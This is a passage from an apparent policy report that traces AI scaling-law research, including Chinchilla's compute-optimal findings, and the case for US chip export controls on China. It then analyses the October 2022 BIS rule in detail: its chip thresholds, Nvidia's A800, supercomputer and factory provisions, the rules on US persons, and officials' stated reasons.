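Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been spending their compute badly. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss to model size and data together:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants (this α differs from Kaplan's). E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because human writing is partly unpredictable. A developer with a fixed computing budget, roughly 6 × N × D operations, has to choose between a larger model and more data. If either is too small, its term in the formula keeps the loss high.

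Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which means a little over three times each for the same increase in compute. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as extrapolating from the early part of training, and gives the new rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

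To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.8 × 10²³ |

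Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. Professional forecasters had not expected any model to score that high by June 2023. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. The two models were the only comparable runs at large scale, so the exact scaling exponents remained uncertain.

Chinchilla supports both the case for talent and the case for chips. A small group of researchers produced a large improvement with no additional compute, but they published the method, so developers in China could use it too. The relationship between compute and loss still held, and in one respect looked more secure. Kaplan's equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days because the training data grew so slowly. Under Chinchilla's rule the data grows much faster, and developers have since gone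 far beyond that amount of compute.

The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. But *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that many companies now train small models on far more data than the rule suggests, because a small model costs less each time someone uses it.

### CSET's case for compute as leverage

CSET's researchers connected these results to foreign policy. The most influential statement came from Ben Buchanan's CSET paper on the AI triad, which summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad has no separate place for people, who make up the bottom layer of NSCAI's "stack". Someone who thinks in terms of the triad will naturally ask which of the three inputs the United States controls.

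Buchanan argued in an August 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, that policymakers focused on data and algorithms and treated computing power as a boring commodity. China did well at data and algorithms, he wrote, while the United States and its allies had a structural advantage in computing power. As evidence that computing power mattered, he cited GPT-3 and the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI had documented. If phone battery life had improved as quickly, a phone that lasted one day in 2012 would have lasted more than 800 years in 2018.

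In the essay, Buchanan recommended more investment in research and in the American and allied chip industries, affordable compute for universities, and export controls on chips or the equipment to make them. He wanted to help universities partly because academics who can't afford compute can't train new experts with it.

Saif Khan did much of the detailed work on hardware. His 2020 report on AI chips, written with Alexander Mann for CSET, describes the concentration of the supply chain in the United States and a few allied democracies as an opportunity for export controls. Its shorter companion, CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, cites the OpenAI trend. Further work on CSET's supply chain project examined each stage of the industry to find where the United States and its allies had the most leverage.

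CSET's stated goal at this point was to keep China reliant on the United States and other democracies for state-of-the-art chips, rather than to ban chip sales. China would stay reliant only while those countries kept selling it chips, which was a reason to control chipmaking equipment instead. Carrick Flynn had advised this in CSET's earlier recommendations, and Buchanan also thought equipment might be the more promising target.

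Others were reaching similar conclusions. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, written while Mark Esper was secretary of defense, begins its case for controls on chipmaking equipment with OpenAI's observation that compute partly drives AI progress. Johns Hopkins APL, which does research for the US military, published an analysis that opposed government control of AI's fundamentals but described limiting China's access to some high-end chips as sensible.

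CSET also argued for talent in these years, with papers on AI education, visas for researchers and immigration generally. This work was compatible with an emphasis on chips, and the two subjects overlapped. Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt argued for CSET that American chip companies depended on foreign graduates, so new immigration restrictions would undermine the effort to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. Buchanan went on to work in the White House. He later told ChinaTalk, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that when he arrived in 2021 he already believed computing power was central but could not prove it.

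### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for using chips as a lever against China needs four premises:

1. More compute yields more capable AI models.
2. Having the most capable models matters for national security.
3. A government can count and withhold chips in a way that it can't count and withhold ideas or people.
4. A country that loses access to advanced chips can't soon make its own.

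If all four are true, the United States can hold back China's AI by restricting its supply of chips, but only until China builds its own chip industry. Some of the four are better supported than others.

The link from compute to capability had the best evidence. By the summer of 2020 OpenAI had a formula, a successful extrapolation over two orders of magnitude and a model with abilities that its smaller versions lacked. But the evidence came almost entirely from language models, and it describes what happens when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else. A rival with fewer chips could still catch up by using a better method, and Chinchilla soon showed how much a better method can help.

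The link from capability to security had the least evidence behind it. Flynn wrote for CSET that there would be substantial national and global security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI. Esper said that the United States had to lead in the national security applications of AI. Both statements were about what was at stake, which neither scaling paper measured. The closest thing to an experiment was GPT-3's news articles, which would interest anyone running a propaganda campaign. NSCAI expected many military uses of AI to need only modest resources, and on that view a rival would lose little by not having the best models.

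A lead in capability may also be short. CNAS (2024) expected abilities to spread quickly after the first developer reaches them, because better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the cost of matching an older model. If so, denying chips to a rival delays each ability rather than preventing it. The delay is valuable if a war or another important event happens in the meantime, or if the leader can use its models to get further ahead.

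The analysts had a strong case that compute is easier to count and withhold than talent. OpenAI noted in 2018 that compute was "unusually quantifiable", while progress in algorithms and data was hard to track. Girish Sastry, who had worked on GPT-3, and his colleagues later gave the fullest version of the argument, rating compute above talent for how easily a government can detect, withhold or measure it. The point is familiar from arms control. The Arms Control Association's *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* applies it to computing in general, noting that inspectors can test and observe hardware, but that with software there may be no object to track.

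Chips are easier to control than the alternatives, but buyers may still evade the controls on a large scale. CNAS (2023) pointed out that a buyer under a ban could smuggle chips or rent time on them through a cloud service. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) said Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of controlled AI chips.

Researchers are also more mobile than the premise suggests. Lohn described how the Chinese government had tempted some AI researchers to China and coerced others, and said it had also benefited from US policies that repelled foreign talent. A government's policies can therefore drive researchers to a rival, even if it cannot keep them from going.

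The claim that China could not soon make its own chips rested on a long record of failure. Buchanan noted that Chinese planners had expected in 1977 to be competitive within several years, but had lost most of their enthusiasm by the 1990s. They tried again in 2014 with a large national investment fund, aiming to meet 80 percent of domestic demand by 2030. In 2020 the country still imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the rest. Ernst, who had done field research in China the year before, also described the difficulties its AI chip industry faced under US restrictions in *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2020).

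But the earlier failures came when Chinese companies could buy foreign chips that were better than domestic ones. Buchanan recognized this problem and warned that export controls might have diminishing returns, because shutting out Western competitors could help China's industry in the long run. He also warned that the window for acting was probably closing. The premise therefore depends heavily on the word "soon."

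### The objection that the trend could not last

The most direct challenge came from inside CSET. In *AI and Compute*, named after OpenAI's post, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long developers could keep doubling their compute every 3.4 months. They used the cloud price of Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, to calculate when the largest training run on that trend would cost as much as some famous projects.

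| Date on the trend | Cost of the largest training run | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | More than $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | The entire US economy |

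Even if the price of computing fell by half every two years, faster than it had recently been falling, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for the largest model at the time.

Besides money, chip supply was also a limit. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed every chip in every data center for three years. Coordinating the chips was also getting harder. Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2021, was so large that each copy took up 280 GPUs, and passing results between so many chips can cause congestion that slows the whole system.

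Better algorithms had helped, but not nearly enough to replace the growth in compute. In 2018, a developer could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the compute it had needed in 2012. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. If compute could no longer grow this fast, researchers would have to improve their methods much faster than before, or choose problems that needed less compute. One such problem was predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's system for this, AlphaFold, had trained for only a few weeks on 16 chips.

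From this, Lohn and Musser drew the opposite lesson to Buchanan's. They argued that improving algorithms and getting thousands of chips to work together takes far more human expertise than buying more chips, so the government should put its effort into education, visas for AI researchers and making the country attractive to immigrants. They still called compute extremely important and wanted academics to have more of it. Their report came out nine months before the October 2022 rule, so the institution that had done most to promote the case for chips was still publishing arguments for talent at that point.

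Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling trend would end. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes slower growth since the start of the 2020s. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) reports that training compute grew 350-million-fold over 13 years, or a doubling every five and a half months. The old trend would have reached about 5 billion petaflop/s-days by the time xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is equivalent to about 5.8 million, nearly a thousand times less. At Lohn and Musser's prices, Grok 4's training compute would have cost $2.6 billion, still less than the National Ignition Facility.

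Lohn and Musser were less successful in expecting the field to turn away from scale. The four largest US cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, more than the $450 billion they gave for a year of the Apollo program. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the projection was for one training run, while the companies are building data centers that will train many models and serve customers for years. Even so, private companies found far more money for chips than the projection's comparisons made plausible.

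The slowdown also weakened the argument for chip controls less than it might seem. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is a doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, the leader takes about 19 months to increase its compute tenfold, so a rival held to a tenth of the leader's compute is about 19 months behind. Under the old trend, it would have been about 11 months behind.

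## What the October 2022 export rule controlled

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) released a rule that required a licence to sell AI chips to China, and said it would presume against granting one. NSCAI would have let American companies make these sales in return for a certificate and a quarterly report. The rule was an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. Its main parts came into force over two weeks, and BIS estimated how many extra licence applications each would bring.

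| What needed a licence | In force from | Extra applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, and computers containing them | October 21 | 1,600 |
| Listed chipmaking equipment | October 7 | 50 |
| Other goods for advanced chip factories and toolmakers in China | October 7 | 25 |
| Chips and computers for Chinese supercomputers | October 21 | 5 |
| Support by "U.S. persons" for advanced chipmaking in China | October 12 | 5 |

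### The threshold for chips

BIS gives each kind of controlled product a code. The rule created the code 3A090 for chips that meet two conditions at once:

- The chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all its connections except those to working memory.
- Its processing score is at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

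Multiplying operations per second by their bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The exporter has to calculate the score at whichever precision makes it highest, using the top speed in the manufacturer's brochure. The first condition also covers chips that are "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a seller can't avoid it with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

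Neither condition mentions AI. Kendler (2022), the official in charge of the rule, told companies in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters and not on any definition of AI. An exporter could therefore check a chip against its data sheet, while NSCAI's certificate would have depended on how the buyer intended to use the chip.

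A second code, 4A090, covers computers, circuit boards and other components that contain at least one controlled chip. BIS also created a lower category for chips that reach 8 trillion operations or 150 gigabytes per second. These chips needed a licence for export to Iran, Syria or North Korea, but not to China unless another part of the rule applied.

### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second. Its processing score is:

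312 × 16 = 4,992

That is 4 percent above the limit, and the transfer rate is exactly at its limit. BIS had evidently based the threshold on this chip. In late August it had sent Nvidia and its competitor AMD letters requiring licences for their best chips. According to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100*, Nvidia's letter also covered future chips above thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100".

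Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for China with the same processing speed and slower connections.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Processing score | Transfer rate | Within 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 trillion | 2,000 | 300 gigabytes per second | No |
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 gigabytes per second | Yes |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 gigabytes per second | No |

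The transfer condition made sense because the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. A fast chip with slow connections is less useful for this, but it can still run small models or process images. By controlling only chips with both high speed and fast connections, BIS seemed to single out those best suited to large clusters. Kendler said BIS had scoped the measures narrowly to affect commerce as little as possible.

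The trouble is that a chip has to miss only one of the two limits to escape, and the transfer rate was the cheaper one to give up. Suppose an A100 cluster spends 20 percent of its time waiting for data to cross these connections. Cutting their speed by a third makes each transfer take 1.5 times as long, so the whole job takes:

0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1

Training takes 10 percent longer unless the buyer gets about 10 percent more chips. A developer who neither trained longer nor added chips would end up with a loss about half a percent higher, by Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The 20 percent figure for waiting is only an illustration. If waiting took up half the time, training would take 25 percent longer. But engineers can also have the chips calculate while data is on its way, and then a somewhat slower connection may barely lengthen training.

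The cap also restricted the wrong connections. In a typical A100 cluster, the 600-gigabyte-per-second links join the eight chips inside one server, while the servers communicate over a much slower network. As a cluster grows, more of its traffic depends on that network, which the chip threshold did not cover. In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to the A800 and the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia delivers hard-truth to investors* describes both as designed for the Chinese market.

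*U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales to Chinese customers in a single quarter. Its share price fell 2.4 percent on August 31 and another 6.6 percent after the market closed (finanzen.at, 2022). Nvidia also did part of its work on the H100 in China and feared that the new requirement would delay the chip. The government soon let that work continue and allowed Nvidia to keep filling orders through Hong Kong for a year (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*, 2022).

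The $400 million was about a tenth of Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia Q3 FY23 results* shows that this revenue still grew 31 percent from a year earlier. In its *Earnings Call Transcript*, Nvidia said that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the lost sales. BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2023 Earnings Call* identifies the alternative as the A800. The quarter ended nine days after the chip controls took effect, so the results mostly reflect the August letters, but they suggest that Chinese customers were switching to other chips more than they were going without.

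### What counted as a supercomputer

The rule still controlled some A800 exports, because it also restricted what Chinese buyers could build. An exporter needed a licence for many chips and computers below the 3A090 threshold if it knew they were for a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is the volume of 400 racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet high.

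An A800 can do up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so the number needed to reach the limit is:

100,000 trillion ÷ 19.5 trillion ≈ 5,130 chips

The chips would fit easily, since 400 racks would need to hold only 13 each. A seller who knew that a Chinese customer planned a cluster this size therefore needed a licence, even for A800s.

A smaller cluster of 5,000 A800s, running for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, would still supply about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 11 times the training compute of GPT-3. The definition was also weak because it measured performance in the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use for simulations, while AI training mostly uses lower precision. A chip designer could reduce high-precision performance without losing much low-precision performance. A company could also spread its machines through a larger building, so that no 41,600 cubic feet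 contained enough of them to meet the definition. Kendler advised exporters who did not know a customer's floor space to ask BIS.

The control also depended on what the seller knew. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't excuse a company. But a seller could honestly not know how a distributor's customers would combine their chips. In April 2025, an outside group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that the Chinese company Tencent had very likely broken the supercomputer rule. Tencent had installed H20s, a later Nvidia chip below the export threshold, in a facility that trained a large model. The group thought the cluster behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model probably broke the rule too. These were the group's readings of the rule, not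 findings by BIS.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs the A100 in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Ordinary export controls would not apply to a foreign-made chip going straight from Taiwan to China unless it had enough American content. The rule therefore included a new foreign direct product rule, which applied US licensing to a foreign-made chip under three conditions:

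1. The chip met the 3A090 threshold.
2. It was the direct product of certain US technology or software, or came from a plant with a major component that was.
3. The seller knew that the chip, or something containing it, was going to China.

The second condition is easy to meet, since advanced chip factories rely on American equipment.

The rule also restricted Chinese chip designers, because they depended on American design software and foreign factories. A Chinese company that used this software to design a chip above the threshold now needed a US licence to send the production data out of China, for example to a factory in Taiwan. The factory was supposed to check for the licence, because proceeding without one would also break US law.

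A separate provision covered 28 organisations already on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that suppliers need a special licence to sell to. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centres, four universities and six companies that mainly sold AI or surveillance products, such as SenseTime and Megvii. Most of the others designed chips or built computers. Suppliers already needed a licence to sell the 28 anything subject to US export rules, but many foreign-made chips were outside those rules. The provision extended the rules to foreign-made electronics for the 28 that depended on listed US technology, whatever their performance, so TSMC would need a licence to make even a low-performance processor for one of them.

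The third foreign direct product rule did the same for parts going into Chinese supercomputers.

### Factories and the machines in them

The controls on chipmaking were meant to keep China from replacing the chips it could no longer buy. The new code 3B090 lists 11 kinds of machine that deposit thin films of metal and other materials on a wafer. Kendler said that only the United States produced these machines. The list does not include lithography machines, which NSCAI had focused on. BIS planned to propose the new limits in 2023 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

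A broader provision applied to every item subject to US export rules, down to a spare valve, if the exporter knew it would help develop or produce chips at an advanced factory in China. A factory counted as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips, which do calculations, with transistors that rise above the surface of the chip or at the 16 or 14 nanometer generation or below
- DRAM, the working memory in computers, at 18 nanometers or less
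- NAND, the flash memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Exporters needed a licence to supply a factory with chipmaking machines, materials, software or technology even if they did not know what the factory made. The rule also covered parts for Chinese companies developing their own chipmaking equipment. These provisions addressed CSET's warning that a country denied only chips would build its own factories.

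The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) that each building counts as a separate factory. One advanced production line makes the whole building subject to the control, but an older line in the building next door is unaffected. This gave Chinese companies a reason to house advanced and older lines in separate buildings.

### When BIS would grant a licence

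BIS would presumptively refuse license applications to send chips above the threshold to China, whoever the customer was. For chipmaking, it made an exception for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries, and would judge their applications case by case. A South Korean memory maker seeking equipment for its Chinese plant could therefore get a case-by-case review, while an American company seeking A100s for a data center in Beijing would face a presumption of refusal. The text of the regulation limits the exception to chipmaking, although some summaries, including Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), describe it as covering chips as well.

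BIS also let some multinational companies continue operating in China for a year. A temporary general licence allowed foreign and American companies to keep testing and assembling advanced chips in China until April 2023, as long as the chips then left the country.

Under the rule, owners of chips already in China could keep using them, and suppliers could still repair them and update their software if the original export had been legal. The rule made no such exception for the newly listed chipmaking machines, so a Chinese factory could lose access to American spare parts for equipment it had already bought.

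The chip licence also depended on the chip's destination, not its owner. Unless one of the 28 listed organisations was involved, a Chinese company could buy A100s for a data center in Singapore without this licence. Hong Kong counted as part of China from the start, but Macau only from January 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023).

### American engineers in China

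The rule's controls on goods did not cover Dutch or Japanese machines that contained too little American technology for US law to apply, so an American engineer could still have installed one in a Chinese factory. The section on "U.S. persons" addressed this gap. It required them to get a licence before supplying an advanced chip factory in China with equipment not subject to US export rules, helping to ship such equipment there or servicing it. BIS would again refuse applications by default, with the same case-by-case exception for factories owned by companies from the US and friendly countries.

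US persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, wherever they live. The term also covers American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States.

Congress had authorised BIS to control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction anywhere in the world. Those controls generally applied only to people who knew about the connection to weapons. BIS took the unusual step of using the rule to "inform" all US persons that work on advanced Chinese chips could involve such support, so they needed a licence for that work even if nobody knew what the chips were for.

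Americans could still work for a Chinese chipmaker under this provision, but some tasks required a licence. BIS said in its October FAQs, issued 16 days after the provision took effect, that they needed one to authorise or make a delivery, or to service the equipment. They did not need one for clerical work such as arranging shipment, or for development and production work that was not directly connected to supplying or servicing particular items. An American executive who approved the delivery of a Japanese etching machine needed a licence, as did an American technician who repaired it, but a colleague who prepared the financial documents did not. An American who worked on chip design might not need one either. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) nevertheless warned that virtually any direct support by a US person for servicing would be prohibited.

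Within days of the rule, ASML told its US staff to stop serving customers in China, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American employees to stop work on developing components and machines. Both instructions were broader than the FAQs later required. BIS had forecast only five licence applications a year under the provision's main clause, which suggests it expected most affected people to stop the work rather than ask permission.

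### Chinese engineers in the United States

The rule was much more lenient toward Chinese engineers at American chip companies. The new China licence requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports", according to the regulation, and BIS gave no reason for this exemption. Without it, the companies would have needed a licence for each Chinese employee who worked with the technology behind a controlled chip.

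A Chinese engineer at Nvidia in California could therefore keep working on the H100 without a licence under the new controls. Sending the chip's design files to a colleague in Shanghai would require a licence, even if the colleague was American. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, understood the exemption in the same way and told its staff that they needed no licence to share the newly controlled technology with Chinese nationals in the United States.

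The exemption covered only the new requirements, so older controls on other chipmaking technology still applied to Chinese employees. Nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria still needed licences for the new categories, because a separate set of controls applied to them. A Chinese engineer was also a US person while in the United States, and so needed a licence to help supply or service equipment for an advanced factory in China.

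An engineer who left the United States was no longer bound by the restriction on helping China's chip industry, unless he or she was a US citizen or permanent resident or had refugee or asylum status. Taking design files to China would still be an export, but the rule did not stop a Chinese engineer without any of these statuses from going home with years of American experience and maintaining Dutch machines for a Chinese chipmaker. An American with the same skills would have needed a licence for that job. So would a Chinese engineer with a green card, because a permanent resident remains a US person anywhere in the world. The automatic green cards that NSCAI had proposed for foreign PhD graduates would therefore have brought more Chinese engineers under the restriction, as well as encouraging them to stay.

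## Why the October 2022 rule was written

In the rule's preamble, BIS explained its reasons in terms of weapons, military planning and surveillance, without mentioning language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. It also singled out many organisations that it had already restricted for their part in military supercomputing. BIS released the rule about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced language models to the general public. People later debated chip controls as part of a contest to build AGI.

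### The reasons BIS gave

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve the calculations for its weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It was also using them to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion operations per second, and had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. BIS also objected on human rights grounds to China's use of AI to monitor and track its citizens.

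The United States had long banned sales to China of anything designed or modified for military use, so the new rule was about commercial goods. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official whose law practice represented many of the affected companies, explained the reasoning in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. Modern weapons depend on advanced computing, which depends on advanced chips. Making those chips requires special machines and software, and Americans help keep the machines running. Export controls had traditionally covered products more closely connected to weapons, such as chips that could withstand radiation. BIS was now controlling goods several steps further removed from weapons, and nearly all the customers for those goods are civilian.

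BIS justified the rule by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to let the armed forces benefit from civilian technology. If the military can use what a private company buys, a supplier learns little about military use by checking who the customer is. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) extended this reasoning, arguing that China's ability to make advanced chips was itself a security risk, regardless of who used the chips or why.

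BIS published little evidence for its claims about the military, and Rasser and Wolf noted that most of the details were classified. On nuclear weapons, BIS cited a US intelligence assessment from April 2021 that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. That is evidence that China was building more warheads, but not that it needed A100s to design them. American laboratories designed the warheads in today's US arsenal on computers far slower than a single A100. But simulation matters more to a country that has given up test explosions, as China did in 1996.

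The public evidence was better for military AI. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that procurement records had for years shown the Chinese government and military openly seeking US chips for AI surveillance systems and new military AI supercomputers.

### From four institutions to a whole country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been making the nuclear argument since 2015, when its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three national supercomputing centers. NUDT had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, and US officials believed both machines were supporting nuclear explosive work. Over the next seven years BIS extended the controls in steps.

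| Date | Buyers affected | What suppliers needed a licence to sell | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT and three supercomputing centers | Anything subject to US export rules | Nuclear explosive activities |
| June 2019 | Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute and three chip companies linked to Sugon | The same | Exascale computing with military users |
| April 2021 | Four more supercomputing centers and three chip design organisations | The same | Military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction |
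| August 2022 | All of China and Russia | The most advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD | Military use or diversion |
| October 2022 | All of China | Any company's chips above the threshold | Weapons, military AI and surveillance |

A listed buyer can evade a list of names by using a different one. By 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found NUDT buying goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", at four addresses that were not on the list. The alias barely hid the buyer, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defense technology". *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added the alias and five new organisations, with a presumption against granting licences to supply the five. In 2015 BIS had promised to consider each application on its merits.

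The 2015 restrictions stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors directly to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university kept getting them through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers that were among the best in the world. Gregory Allen, who directed the AI governance project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described this failure in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022). He concluded that the Biden administration had given up trying to keep high-end chips from the Chinese military while still allowing sales to Chinese companies. Under a countrywide ban, officials still have to deal with smugglers, but they no longer need to know which customers are fronts for the military.

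When BIS listed seven more organisations in April 2021, Gina Raimondo, Biden's secretary of commerce, called supercomputing vital for developing many, "perhaps almost all", modern weapons (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021). If she was right, restricting seven organisations was a modest response. The 2015, 2019 and 2021 additions account for 16 of the 28 organisations that faced extra restrictions under the October 2022 rule.

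The August 2022 letters changed the approach by restricting a type of chip regardless of who was buying it. Nvidia told investors, in a filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, that the government's reason was the risk of a "military end use" or "military end user" in China or Russia. The official reason was still military, although AI developers were by then a major market for these chips.

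### "As large of a lead as possible"

President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, gave a broader reason on September 16, 2022, at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue NSCAI's work. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most in the coming decade (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, an approach he called a "sliding scale". For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

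Under a sliding scale, the United States lets a rival buy better chips as American chips improve, so the rival stays two generations behind but keeps advancing. Allen reported that the administration now intended to hold the October thresholds constant. If the best chips double in performance every two years, after six years they will be eight times as powerful as a chip at a fixed limit. Sullivan was rejecting a goal that NSCAI had set 18 months earlier, which was to stay at least two generations ahead in microelectronics. NSCAI had also wanted to raise the reporting threshold for AI chips as they improved.

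Sullivan also drew a lesson from the war in Ukraine. He said that the restrictions the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and wear down its forces over time, as well as keep technology out of the wrong hands. Another model was the Trump administration's effort to keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. Sullivan later said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that the Biden administration had built on this kind of choke point restriction with its chip controls.

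Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security on Sullivan's staff, came closer to naming the kind of AI that OpenAI was building. On September 30, a week before the rule, a moderator asked him about Nvidia's letter at an event recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). Chhabra said the government was concerned about how some countries might use these chips in modeling, large language models and weapons development. He pointed out that the restrictions combined computing power with the speed at which chips exchange data.

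It was a passing remark in a live interview, so it can't show how much language models influenced the decision. But it shows that the official in charge of technology policy at the National Security Council was thinking about them two months before ChatGPT was released.

Chhabra also said the administration chose to restrict technologies that were hard to copy and took years of engineering experience to master. It saw no point in restricting something that China could quickly reproduce or that a company in another country would sell instead. These criteria favour controls on chipmaking equipment over controls on algorithms. They are for judging whether a control would work, and offer little evidence of what the government wanted to achieve with it.

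### The group that arrived in 2021

Ben Buchanan, who had argued in 2020 for using computing power as a lever, described the rule's origins to ChinaTalk in late 2025. He said a small group had come to the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI. He named Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. His own conviction came from the scaling papers, and GPT-3 had strengthened it.

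The group needed until 2022 to persuade the rest of the government. Buchanan recalled that few people cared about AI while the White House was dealing with the pandemic, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. At one meeting somebody told him, "You've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice." He accepted that some delay was reasonable, since the group was proposing to cut off one of the world's largest countries from the products of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

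Sullivan gave the group a chance to make its case. He said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he had created a new directorate for technology and national security, and had taken it upon himself to keep up with subjects such as chip controls. Buchanan wanted the controls to be as aggressive as possible, but acknowledged that Sullivan had to balance concerns that Buchanan did not.

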